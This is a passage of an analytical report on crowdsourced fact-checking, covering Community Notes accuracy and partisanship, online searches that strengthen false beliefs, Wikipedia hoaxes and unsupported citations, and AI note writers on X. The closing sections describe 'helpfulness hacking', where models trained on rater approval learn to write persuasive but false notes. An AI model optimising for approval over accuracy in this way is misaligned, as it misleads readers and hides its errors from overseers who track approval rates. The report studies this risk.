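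The researchers say their study differed from Allen and colleagues' in three ways. They used only articles from low-quality sites, had participants read the full article rather than the headline and opening lines, and collected judgements before anyone was likely to have published a fact-check. Many of Allen and colleagues' articles, by contrast, were months or years old.

Resnick and colleagues' data help distinguish between these explanations, because their raters judged 98 of the same low-quality articles weeks or months later. Groups of 19 or more raters predicted another journalist's ratings better than three journalists did. A crowd can therefore judge articles from poor sources well, so the earlier result is more likely to have occurred because the stories were fresh. We can't be sure, because Resnick and colleagues also used different journalists and screened their raters with a knowledge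 quiz.

Chance may also account for some of the gap. Resnick and colleagues calculate that with 135 articles, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a crowd of 25 at 62% and a fact-checker at 69% could be equally good. Once we correct the benchmark in one study and allow for the margin of error in the other, the two studies' results are much closer than their conclusions suggest. A crowd is somewhat worse than one fact-checker, or about as good.

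### Volunteers who choose what to judge

Allen et al. and Godel et al. assigned articles to raters, but volunteers on Birdwatch, the forerunner of Community Notes, chose which tweets to assess. *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (Saeed, Traub et al., 2022) matched 2,208 tweets that had Birdwatch notes to claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Each note's writer had labelled the tweet as misleading or not, and the researchers used the majority label when a tweet had several notes. The professionals had reached a clear verdict on 1,793 of the tweets.

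| Professional verdict on the claim | Volunteers: misleading | Volunteers: not misleading | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not credible | 1,476 | 62 | 55 |
| Credible or mostly credible | 170 | 16 | 14 |

Volunteers and professionals agreed on 1,492 tweets, or 83%. Saeed and colleagues call this high agreement, but labeling every tweet misleading would have matched the professionals on 1,593, or 89%. The volunteers called 93% of the "not credible" tweets misleading, but also 85% of the credible ones, so their labels gave almost no evidence of which tweets were credible.

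The volunteers may still have been able to tell true from false. People mostly write notes on tweets they consider misleading, so the table omits the many true tweets they read and left alone. Some disagreements also came from poor matches. For example, one tweet reported that police said a video showed a gun in a boy's hand, but the matched fact-check addressed whether he was holding it when an officer approached him.

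Saeed and colleagues also looked at notes that reached Twitter's old helpfulness threshold of 84%. Such notes appeared on 533 of the matched tweets, and 333 notes had labels that agreed with the professionals. If each of these tweets had one such note, the agreement rate was 62%, compared with 68% for all 2,208 tweets. Both percentages include tweets on which the professionals reached no clear verdict. These figures show no sign that notes rated helpful had more accurate labels, although checking a note's label is a much cruder test than checking its text.

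Raters failed more clearly when judging sources. Of 656 notes with usable data, 238 cited websites that journalists rated highly but most Birdwatch raters did not consider high-quality. For example, one tweet called Joe Biden "President In Name Only". A Birdwatch user replied in a note that Biden was president and linked to PolitiFact and the Associated Press, but 12 of the 14 raters rejected those sources.

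Politics also affected which tweets people checked. Allen, Martel and Rand found that Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check Republicans' tweets as Democrats' tweets, according to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022). Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to check Democrats' tweets as Republicans'. The two sides also disagreed about whose notes were helpful:

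| | Notes by Democrats rated helpful | Notes by Republicans rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic raters | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republican raters | 25.9% | 87.1% |

Differences in the notes' quality can't explain this pattern on their own, because both groups would then tend to prefer the same side's notes.

Rand argues that partisan targeting could still work well if each side mostly flags the other's false claims. Professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 tweets that volunteers had flagged, and at least one fact-checker agreed that the tweet was misleading for 86% of them. That supports Rand's argument, but agreement from one fact-checker is an easy standard to meet. If three fact-checkers each wrongly flagged 30% of accurate tweets, independently of one another, 66% of those tweets would get at least one flag.

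### Searching online can strengthen a false belief

If raters go wrong because they rely on cues, making them check the story might help. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, with five experiments using popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites. They classed each article as either true or false/misleading according to the most common verdict among professional fact-checkers.

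In studies 1 and 5, the researchers randomly assigned people to search online or not. In the other three, participants judged an article, searched, and judged it again. The table shows, in percentage points, how much searching raised the share of people who called an article true.

| Study | When people judged the articles | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
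| 2 | Within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Three to six months later, same articles as study 2 | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Within 72 hours, COVID-19 only | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Within 72 hours, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Belief in false articles rose significantly in all five studies. In study 1, the share of people who believed a false article rose from about 30% to 36%, a relative increase of 19%. In study 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false or misleading changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

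Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, especially those from low-quality sites. In study 1, it seems mainly to have lowered the threshold for calling any story true. If people there believed 65% of true articles before searching and 72.2% afterwards, the gap between the belief rates for true and false articles would grow slightly, from 35 to 36.5 percentage points. But the ratio of the two rates would fall from about 2.2 to 2.0, so a verdict of "true" would be slightly weaker evidence that a story is true.

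Study 5 suggests why searching online made people more likely to believe false articles. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Searches about false articles exposed 38% of people to at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% for searches about true ones. People were more likely to believe a false article than those who hadn't searched when at least a tenth of their results were unreliable, but not when all their results were very reliable.

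Aslett and colleagues explain this with "data voids", topics on which a search engine finds little credible information. Low-quality sites copy stories from one another, while reliable outlets may never cover them, so a search can return several pages that seem to confirm a false article. One article in the study described an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered".

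Pasting the article's headline or web address into Google was particularly risky. For false articles, 77% of such searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. But only about 9% of all searches used a pasted headline or address. If that share held for false articles, these searches would account for about a quarter of those that returned an unreliable site, so better advice about search terms would solve only part of the problem.

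The researchers did not randomise the quality of the results, so we can't conclude that bad results caused the false beliefs. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste headlines and to see unreliable sites, and they may also be easier to mislead. There were also few false articles: 13 in study 1 and 17 in study 5. When the researchers kept only articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effects in the first four studies were in the same direction, but two were no longer significant on the true-or-not measure.

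### When looking for evidence helps

Resnick and colleagues found that research improved people's judgements. They used 368 articles, comprising most of Allen and colleagues' set and another set from the Godel team. Three groups of 54 raters judged each article. The first group did no research, the second searched for evidence and submitted the best link they found, and the third reviewed links that the searchers had submitted. Each group had equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Four journalists also researched and rated the articles.

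| | No research | Own search | Others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one rater with one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Agreement among raters | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 16 | More than 54 |

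Individually, people who searched for themselves and people who reviewed others' links judged news stories about equally well. Those who reviewed others' links agreed more with one another, but in larger panels they did worse than those who searched. Resnick and colleagues suggest that looking at the same links led them to make the same errors.

As a crowd grows, its correlation with a journalist approaches *r*/√ρ, where *r* is the correlation for one rater and ρ is the agreement among raters. More agreement therefore lowers this limit unless *r* rises enough to offset it. Using the table, we estimate the limit at about 0.71 without research, 0.77 with separate searches and 0.73 with others' links.

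These results do not necessarily contradict those of Aslett and colleagues, because the teams measured different things. Aslett and colleagues counted how many people believed false articles, while Resnick and colleagues measured how well ratings across all articles tracked a journalist's. Suppose searching raises the average accuracy score of false articles from 3.0 to 3.2 and that of true articles from 4.6 to 5.2. People now believe false articles more, but the gap between the two scores has also grown, so the ratings may track a journalist's better. In both studies where Aslett and colleagues compared separate groups, as Resnick and colleagues did, searching raised belief in true articles by more percentage points than belief in false ones.

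Differences between the raters may also matter. Resnick and colleagues required people to pass quizzes and submit a link, and many dropped out. Of the people assigned to search for themselves, 28% qualified, compared with 41% of those assigned to do no research. The researchers acknowledge that the searchers who qualified may have been more diligent or skilled to begin with. The age of the articles is a less convincing explanation, since Aslett and colleagues found nearly the same effect on false articles months after publication.

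The two sets of results are probably compatible, but Resnick and colleagues did not report separately how searching changed ratings of false articles. Raters who searched did reach near-unanimous verdicts on more articles at both ends of the scale, including "false or extremely misleading", so searching seems to have helped them recognise at least some false stories.

### How a larger crowd can become more wrong

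A crowd is most likely to be right when most members would lean towards the truth on their own and their mistakes have different causes. Crowds are well suited to judging old stories with published fact-checks, and political stories that one side believes too readily and the other too reluctantly. A new false story with a distinctive phrase is harder, because people on both sides may search for the phrase on the same search engine and find the same copies of the story.

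Suppose 45% of people believe such a story before searching and 55% believe it afterwards. If 25 people judge independently at those rates, the chance that a majority calls the story true rises from 31% to 69%. With 101 people, it rises from 16% to 84%, so the larger crowd is less likely to be wrong before the search but more likely to be wrong after it.

Readers may be no more cautious about a crowd's verdict than about an expert's. The study *Trust the crowd* found that crowdsourced and expert fact-checks were equally effective at reducing people's confidence in misinformation.

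## Wikipedia hoaxes and citations that do not support the text

The crowds described so far rated notes or judged whether news stories were true. Wikipedia's editors mostly accept or remove text instead. Anyone can add a sentence to most articles, and it stays until somebody takes it out. Approval on Wikipedia therefore usually means that no editor has objected strongly enough to remove the claim.

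A Wikipedia sentence that nobody checks stays visible, while a note on X that nobody rates stays hidden. A shortage of attention therefore leads to wrong approvals on Wikipedia and wrong rejections on X.

Some approval is more deliberate. Patrollers are experienced volunteers who review new articles and either accept them or flag them as suspicious. *Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia* (2019) describes volunteers, especially patrollers, as the site's main defence against fake news. Editors can also award "good article" or "featured article" status after a closer review.

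In the early 2010s, Wikipedia's Article Feedback Tool let readers give an article up to five stars for being trustworthy, with separate ratings for being objective, complete and well written. On the form, "trustworthy" meant having enough citations, from trustworthy sources. A reader could judge that by glancing at the reference list, so an article could earn five stars for trustworthiness even if its sources didn't support it.

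Readers' trust also depends on where they think a text comes from. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's volunteers, describes two experiments in which 1,222 participants judged information in mock-ups of Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Participants found the same text less credible as a Wikipedia article than as output from either of the other two, so the difference can't reflect accuracy.

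Expert audits give a better idea of how accurate surviving text is. In 2005, the journal *Nature* had reviewers compare science articles in Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica. They found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica. *On Trusting Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2009) calculated from the raw data that Wikipedia averaged 3.9 errors per article and Britannica 3.0. Wikipedia's quality also varied more. It had more error-free articles than Britannica, but also two that were worse than Britannica's worst.

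### How long hoaxes survive

A hoax article describes a person, event or thing that doesn't exist. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected 21,218 hoax articles from the English Wikipedia. They counted an article as a hoax if it had gone through patrol, an editor had flagged it as a possible hoax, and editors had then deleted it after a discussion.

Patrollers reviewed 80% of new articles within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. Most of the hoaxes didn't last much longer than that.

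| Time since patrol | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| One hour | 90% |
| One day | 92% |
| One week | 94% |
| One month | 96% |
| One year | About 99% |

After the first hour, detection slowed sharply. A hoax that had lasted a day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year.

Kumar and colleagues also count 12,901 hoaxes that the patroller correctly flagged and 2,692 that the patroller let through, so patrollers wrongly approved about 17% of these hoaxes. Editors also mistakenly flagged 960 real articles, which they later cleared. These were about 4% of the flagged articles on which editors reached a verdict.

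An article's survival is still evidence that it is real. If nearly all real articles last a year and only 1% of hoaxes do, then by the earlier formula, lasting a year multiplies the odds that an article is real by about 100. But Kumar and colleagues could count only hoaxes that editors had found. If editors never find 5% of all hoaxes, about 6% of hoaxes last more than a year, and the multiplier falls to about 17.

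Some hoaxes escaped notice for years. When the researchers ran a hoax-detecting program on Wikipedia, it flagged an article about Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, which had been online for six years and 11 months. An editor confirmed that it was a hoax and deleted it. Another hoax, about a "Bicholim conflict", passed the review for "good article" status and kept that status for about five years, until it was exposed in 2012.

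Hoaxes with more daily views tended to disappear sooner, as we might expect when more people see them, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.23). Hoaxes that lasted longer also had more total views, which counts against the idea that a hoax is exposed once a certain number of people have read it. There were 375 hoaxes with more than 1,000 views each, including 24 with more than 10,000.

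### What makes a hoax convincing

To find out how well ordinary readers recognise hoaxes, Kumar and colleagues showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax. They had to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. The researchers made 320 different pairs from 64 hoaxes and 64 real articles, and ten people judged each pair.

People chose correctly 66% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A machine-learning classifier was right for 86% of the same pairs.

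This was a hard test. All 64 hoaxes had lasted at least a month and attracted at least five views a day, so they had already fooled people. The researchers had also matched the hoaxes and the real articles for length, links and formatting, so those features were nearly useless as clues. People would probably do better on typical hoaxes, most of which patrollers catch at once. But the participants knew that one article in each pair was fake, a warning that casual Wikipedia readers don't get.

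The classifier also used information that the participants lacked, namely the article author's editing history, earlier mentions of the subject in other articles, and how closely the linked articles were connected to one another. When the researchers restricted it to visible features such as length and formatting, its accuracy fell to 47%, about the same as guessing. People did better, presumably because they understood what the articles were about. They identified an invented "Breast Touching Festival of China" as a hoax 88% of the time, but a fake Malaysian television channel only 33%.

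Surface features misled participants, who tended to suspect the shorter article although the hoax was more often the longer one. They also suspected articles with fewer links to other Wikipedia pages and, to a lesser extent, those with less of Wikipedia's usual formatting. The third of hoaxes hardest to spot were typically about 2.7 times as long as the easiest third. Most participants also mistook a real article about DXMM, a Philippine radio station, for a hoax. It was short and clumsily worded, with no sections or links, and participants judged it correctly only 31% of the time.

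Editors may rely on similar cues. Kumar and colleagues compared hoaxes that had lasted with hoaxes that patrollers had caught, and with real articles from the same dates:

| | Median length in words | Average share of plain text | Median links to other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real articles, never flagged | 71 | 58% | 12 |
| Real articles, wrongly flagged | 81 | 81% | 3 |
| Hoaxes that lasted | 134 | 71% | 11 |
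| Hoaxes caught at patrol | 105 | 92% | 0 |

An article with a high share of plain text has few links, images, references or information boxes. By this measure, the real articles that editors wrongly flagged looked less like normal Wikipedia articles than the successful hoaxes did.

These mistakes may also be partly due to the age of the author's account. About a quarter of the wrongly flagged articles came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with about 3% of real articles that nobody flagged. A new account is a reasonable ground for suspicion, and newcomers are also less likely to know how to format an article. The experiment is better evidence that appearance itself matters, because the participants couldn't see who had written the articles.

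Some hoaxers also seem to fake support for their hoaxes by mentioning them in other Wikipedia articles. Among the hoaxes that lasted, 24% were first mentioned in another article less than an hour before they were created, compared with under 5% of real articles. Anonymous users added 45% of these first mentions, compared with 19% for real articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of those users were the hoaxers themselves.

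### A decade of invented Russian history

From 2012 to 2022, a Chinese Wikipedia editor called Zhemao wrote more than 200 interconnected articles that combined real places and people with invented events, mostly from medieval Russian history. According to Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*, the articles totalled millions of words. One described a great but invented silver mine at Kashin, a real town, and gave details of the mine's soil, social history and refining methods.

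The articles had many citations. Some were to works that didn't exist, such as a Chinese translation of Sergey Solovyov's 29-volume history of Russia. The history itself is real, so a reader who looked up its title would have found it. Other citations led to real pages that didn't support the text, such as one about medieval mining techniques that linked to an article about modern automated mines.

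Zhemao also earned other editors' trust. She claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and to be married to a Russian. She ran at least four other accounts, posing as a doctoral student in Beijing on one of them, to make it look as if other people supported her work. One of her articles, on the Soviet deportation of Chinese people, passed the review for "featured article" status, and editors translated it into English, Arabic and Russian. In early 2022, a veteran editor gave her a barnstar, an award for good work on Wikipedia.

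A novelist, Yifan, exposed her after coming across the silver mine while looking for ideas. He noticed that the Russian Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects were much shorter or didn't exist. He then asked Russian speakers to check the references, and they found that some of the cited pages and editions were not real. Yifan published his findings on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, in June 2022.

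Zhemao apologised the same month. She had no advanced degree and couldn't read Russian, so she had used translation software and filled the gaps from her imagination. Editors deleted most of the articles within weeks.

Chinese Wikipedia's editors checked for proper sources and plagiarism, but they assumed in good faith that obscure sources supported the articles' claims. Few of them could easily have checked a Russian history book, so more editors would probably not have helped. One reader did help, by comparing the articles with another language's version and asking people who could read the sources.

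Kumar and colleagues' classifier might have missed Zhemao's hoaxes too. It used an author's short editing history and a subject's poor fit with the rest of Wikipedia as signs of a hoax, but Zhemao had been editing for years and had written many of the surrounding articles herself.

### False sentences in real articles

Zhemao's case shows how long a falsehood can last but not how often falsehoods last that long. False sentences would be hard to collect from Wikipedia's history because no label marks a single wrong fact in an otherwise accurate article. Magnus, a philosopher, avoided this problem by inserting false sentences and watching what happened to them.

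In November and December 2007, Magnus added invented details to articles about philosophers, and planned to remove them after 48 hours if nobody else had. The raw data in Magnus, *Fibs in Wikipedia*, list 36 false claims. Editors removed 15, flagged three as doubtful and did nothing about the other 18.

Some of the corrections weren't independent, because an editor who spotted one false claim sometimes checked the same user's other changes and removed those too. After adjusting for this and other factors, Magnus reported that editors had corrected or flagged 10 of 28 claims, or 36%. With so few claims, the 95% interval runs from roughly 20% to 55%.

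The same effect explains why informal tests have produced different results. Magnus describes a 2004 test in which Alex Halavais inserted 13 false claims from a single account. Within three hours, somebody noticed the account and undid all its edits. The journalist Dan Tynan added one made-up claim to a technology executive's biography. It stayed for three months, during which people edited the article nearly 200 times.

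Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, reports that editors who responded to Magnus's false claims took a median of two hours and 15 minutes to do so, and that editors on "vandal patrol", who look through recent changes for bad edits, fixed 20–25% of the claims.

These data also show how misleading it can be to study only the falsehoods that somebody found. Of the 36 claims Magnus inserted, editors dealt with 18 within the two days, including 17 on the first day. Those 17 are 94% of the claims that editors dealt with, close to the 92% of known hoaxes that editors flagged within a day, but only 47% of all the claims he inserted. The hoax study had no list of the hoaxes that editors missed, so it can't show what share of all hoaxes editors flagged within a day.

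With so few cases, it is hard to tell which kinds of false claims editors notice. They removed a story about Hegel running drunk and naked through a house while chanting the Lord's Prayer, and left one about Gilbert Ryle tinkering with automated livestock care. Dull falsehoods may last longer, but dullness doesn't explain why editors also left a claim that Salomon Maimon had died of a wound from a duel, which would have been easy to check.

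Luck also played a part in detection. Magnus added a claim that David Hume had wrestled with local sportsmen in Bristol, and nobody questioned it for almost 52 hours. During that time, a vandal filled part of the article with obscenities. The editor who removed them noticed the wrestling claim two minutes later and asked for a citation.

Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results", even though Wikipedia's community had changed a good deal in the meantime. But the first estimate was so imprecise that a similar second result doesn't rule out a moderate change in either direction. Both tests measured only the first response, and a claim that survives two days may still be removed later.

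### Citations that readers rarely open

Magnus's false claims had no sources, which gave editors an easy reason to object. One editor removed an invented detail about Michel Foucault after three minutes and sent an automated warning about adding content without a reliable source. A false claim with a respectable citation might have lasted longer, because an editor would have had to read the source to find the problem.

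Readers are unlikely to do this for them. Piccardi and colleagues found about one reference click per 300 page views overall, with a rate of 0.56% on desktop computers and only 0.13% on mobile devices. Readers were particularly interested in sources that were recent or free to read, and an old history book in a foreign language is neither.

At these rates, an article with 1,000 views a day and 50 references would get roughly three reference clicks a day, or one click on each reference every 17 days. The hoaxes that lasted at least a week had a median of three views a day. At the overall rate, somebody would click on one of a typical hoax's references about once every four months, and that person might only be looking for further reading.

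If readers don't check citations, software might still find the ones most worth checking. *Improving Wikipedia verifiability with AI* (Petroni et al., 2023) describes SIDE, a system built for this purpose. SIDE compares a claim with the source that Wikipedia cites, searches the web for other pages on the subject, and ranks the passages by how well they seem to support the claim. If the existing citation ranks badly, SIDE suggests a replacement.

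The researchers tested SIDE on the 10% of citations it rated most likely to fail verification. People preferred its suggested source to the existing one 70% of the time. In a separate trial, Wikipedia users preferred SIDE's first suggestion twice as often as the existing citation.

These results suggest that software can direct volunteers to weak citations. They don't mean that 70% of the existing citations failed to support the text, because a person can prefer one source to another when both support the claim or when neither does. They also can't be used to estimate how many of Wikipedia's citations are bad overall, since SIDE chose the citations for the test. SIDE learned from existing Wikipedia citations, so it may also have learned some of the habits of the editors who chose them.

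### Articles written with AI

Chatbots have made it much easier to produce long, well-formatted articles with plausible references, like those Zhemao wrote by hand. In the blog post *It took me years to write it* (2023), Magnus relays the computer scientist Jim Hendler's observation that people came to accept Wikipedia partly because its volunteers changed their culture and practices to deal with early worries about it. ChatGPT doesn't have a culture or practices in the same sense, so when someone pastes its output into Wikipedia, the volunteers have to check it.

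*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes how Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students and academics write for Wikipedia, checked new articles from its own programmes. It ran 3,078 of them through Pangram, which detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178, none from before ChatGPT's release. Staff then compared the flagged articles with their sources.

Only about 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that didn't exist. More than two-thirds failed verification because they cited real, relevant-looking sources that didn't contain the information in the text. Many of the sentences citing those sources may have been true, as with the unsupported Community Notes on health, but the staff couldn't repair them without finding new sources or rewriting the text.

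The two-thirds figure applies only to articles that Pangram had flagged. Human writers misuse sources too, so to find out how much worse the flagged articles were than human-written ones, someone would have to run the same check on a random sample of articles that Pangram didn't flag.

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors responded by agreeing that administrators could delete a page without the usual discussion if it showed clear signs of being AI output that no human had reviewed. The signs include sentences addressed to the chatbot's user, references that don't exist, and citations that make no sense, such as a paper on beetles in an article about computing. These are fairly easy to recognise, but they don't include the most common problem that Wiki Education found, which was real sources on the right subject that didn't contain the cited fact.

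In March 2026, the editors went further and prohibited using large language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still ask a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, provided it adds no content, and may use one to translate articles from other languages' Wikipedias. Translators must know both languages well enough to catch the model's mistakes. Zhemao would not have met this condition, because she depended on translation software for her Russian sources.

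## AI-written notes on X, selected and trained by ratings

In September 2025, while Wikipedia's editors were restricting AI-written text, X admitted the first AI note writer, a program that proposes Community Notes for human raters to judge. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), a team that included three members of X's Community Notes staff, made the case for AI writers. They also warned that models optimised for helpfulness scores might learn to write notes that are polished, persuasive and wrong. They call this "helpfulness hacking" and say the risk could grow as models get better at assembling solid-looking evidence for almost any claim.

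A model can learn what pleases raters from millions of ratings at once, while human writers can also learn it, but slowly, from what happens to their own notes.

### Training a model on approval

Chatbot companies often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters are predicted to prefer. Li and colleagues propose a version for notes, called reinforcement learning from community feedback. First, a reward model learns from past ratings to predict how various types of users would rate a note. When the writing model drafts a note, the system uses the predicted ratings to estimate the intercept that the bridging algorithm would give the note. That estimate is the writing model's reward, so training makes high-scoring kinds of draft more common.

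Suppose the model writes two drafts about the electric buses. One repeats the false figure of eleven. The other says, correctly, that the fire service doesn't record engine types and that the two kinds of bus catch fire about equally often. If the reward model predicts an average rating of 0.9 from both camps for the first draft and 0.7 for the second, then with μ at 0.3, as before, their expected intercepts are 0.6 and 0.4. Training will push the model towards the false note. The same training would discourage the correct note on the politician from the earlier example, because that note's intercept was only 0.3.

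Accuracy affects this reward only if past raters marked notes down for errors and the reward model can recognise similar errors in new drafts. Li and colleagues propose rewarding novelty as well, because they worry that a model which only maximises its predicted score will produce notes in one bland, inoffensive style. They also suggest that future models could learn to verify sources automatically, which would do more for accuracy.

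Choosing notes by predicted approval need not make them less accurate. If 10% of a model's drafts are wrong, a filter that imitates the poor raters in the earlier example lowers the share to 7.7%. But training changes the drafts themselves:

| Raters approve | Share of drafts approved | Share of approved notes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of correct drafts, 60% of wrong ones | 78% | 7.7% |
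| 80% of both | 80% | 10% |
| 80% of correct drafts, 90% of wrong ones | 81% | 11.1% |

As the wrong drafts become more convincing, the model's approval rate rises and its accuracy falls. Anyone who watched only the approval rate would think the model was improving.

### How X's own writer works

Anyone who meets X's conditions can run an AI writer, but the largest one, the Community Writer, belongs to X. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Miller, Baxter and their colleague Keith Coleman had also co-written the warning about helpfulness hacking.

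The Community Writer drafts notes with two models. One is a standard version of Grok with detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, has had extra training on data about what people previously found helpful. Miller and colleagues don't specify the reward they used, so it is unclear how closely this training follows the earlier proposal. Both models can search the web and X, and both can decline to write a note. Several other components decide which posts to work on and which drafts to submit:

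| Component | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Notable Post Model | Picks posts worth a note | Which earlier posts got an approved note |
| ClaimOpinion | Picks the best of up to three drafts from each writing model | Raters' past tags and verdicts |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Drops drafts that seem unlikely to win approval | Past Community Notes data |
| Recent Context Rejector | Drops drafts that repeat recent mistakes | The latest 100 approved notes and 100 rejected or deleted ones |
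| Screenshot Rejector | Checks sources for notes on posts with images or video | The post and the cited pages |
| Deletion Model | Withdraws notes that seem likely to fail | The first few ratings |

The Screenshot Rejector is the only one of these components that compares a note with its evidence. The others predict or react to approval. If a note claims that an image is out of context, the Screenshot Rejector requires the cited page to contain exactly the same image. This check is useful, but it doesn't cover text-only posts, and a matching image doesn't prove the claim. In the Los Angeles election rumour, X's collaborative tool confirmed that a screenshot was genuine but got the vote count wrong.

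The filters are strict. In the largest of the four streams of posts that X supplies to AI writers, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts in four weeks and submitted notes for 8,981 of them. Raters approved notes on 946 of those posts.

Some of the filters could also carry raters' mistakes over to later notes. If raters turn down several accurate corrections of a rumour, the Recent Context Rejector may treat the next accurate correction as a repeated mistake. The Deletion Model can act after only three ratings if its confidence is high enough, so an accurate note could disappear before most raters had seen it. Its inputs include which side of the viewpoint scale the ratings came from, but because a note needs support from both sides, early opposition from one side can still lead the model to predict failure even if the note is correct.

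X also uses ratings to limit how many notes AI writers can publish, including writers it did not train. Each writer's daily limit depends on its "hit rate", which is the number of approved notes minus the number rated "Not Helpful", divided by all the writer's recent notes. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can publish up to 50 notes a day, and one with 20% up to 500. If eight of a writer's last ten verdicts are negative, its limit falls to two notes a day. So even if no developer trained a model on ratings, the writers that pleased raters most would come to supply most of the AI notes.

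### Half of the visible notes within a year

AI writers' share of notes rose quickly, especially in the spring of 2026. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, covers the first seven months. The later figures come from Indicator and from Miller and colleagues.

| Period | Writers counted | Share of proposed notes | Share of approved notes |
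|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | All AI writers | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI contributors | Not given | 50.3% |
| 2–29 June 2026 | Community Writer alone | 41% | 52% |

In May, Indicator wrote that power over the notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". By October, DiResta had reported that X itself ran the six AI writers that dominated the programme. Miller and colleagues confirm that the Community Writer uses several accounts.

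X therefore has more influence over its notes than it used to. Its own models now pick the posts and write the text for about half of the notes that readers see, although the designers of Community Notes did not want the company to decide what is true. Raters still decide which notes appear, and the Community Writer has to follow the same rules as outside AI writers.

Much of the AI writers' work adds to what human writers produce. Miller and colleagues report that the number of approved notes per day grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, 42% of posts with an approved note had no note proposed by a human. The researchers take this as a sign that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. But some people may not have seen the post, or may have been unable to improve on a note they had not checked. In either case, people rating notes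 on those posts had no human-written alternative that might have exposed an error.

### Notes by people and by AI on the same posts

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts. The paper compares the AI and human notes using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

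Grok gathered evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It wrote no note for 29% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 7% because evidence was lacking. The researchers did not train these models on ratings, but approval still influenced the design. They asked for sources from across the political spectrum to make the notes more widely acceptable, and the finished notes had to pass checks that included ClaimOpinion.

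Raters of all political leanings preferred the AI notes. The table shows the average share of a note's ratings that were "helpful".

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

But X showed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of this. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. The median human note therefore received 51 ratings, and the median AI note 22. The scoring algorithm's penalty on large intercepts does not grow with the number of ratings, so it reduces a note's score more when the note has few ratings. A well-liked note can therefore miss the threshold.

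Among notes with at least 30 ratings, approval rates were almost equal, at 27.9% for AI notes and 27.0% for human ones. This comparison isn't entirely fair either, because notes get more ratings once X shows them, so requiring 30 ratings partly selects for notes that have already succeeded.

The common-rater analysis deals with the problem better. For each post, the researchers kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on it, so the same people judged all of that post's notes. They then reran X's algorithm on the remaining 13,721 ratings. AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for human notes, a statistically significant difference. The analysis couldn't control for the order in which people read the notes, so what a rater learned from the first note might have affected how they judged the second.

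The advantage is also small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were the same 71% of the time. When they differed, the AI note received the higher rating 54.4% of the time.

### What raters liked about the AI notes

The reasons raters ticked suggest why they preferred the AI notes. The first two rows of the table are shares of favourable ratings, and the rest are shares of unfavourable ones. A "somewhat helpful" rating can count as either.

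| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Cites good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Uses unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Sources missing or unreliable | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect information | 24.0% | 22.6% |

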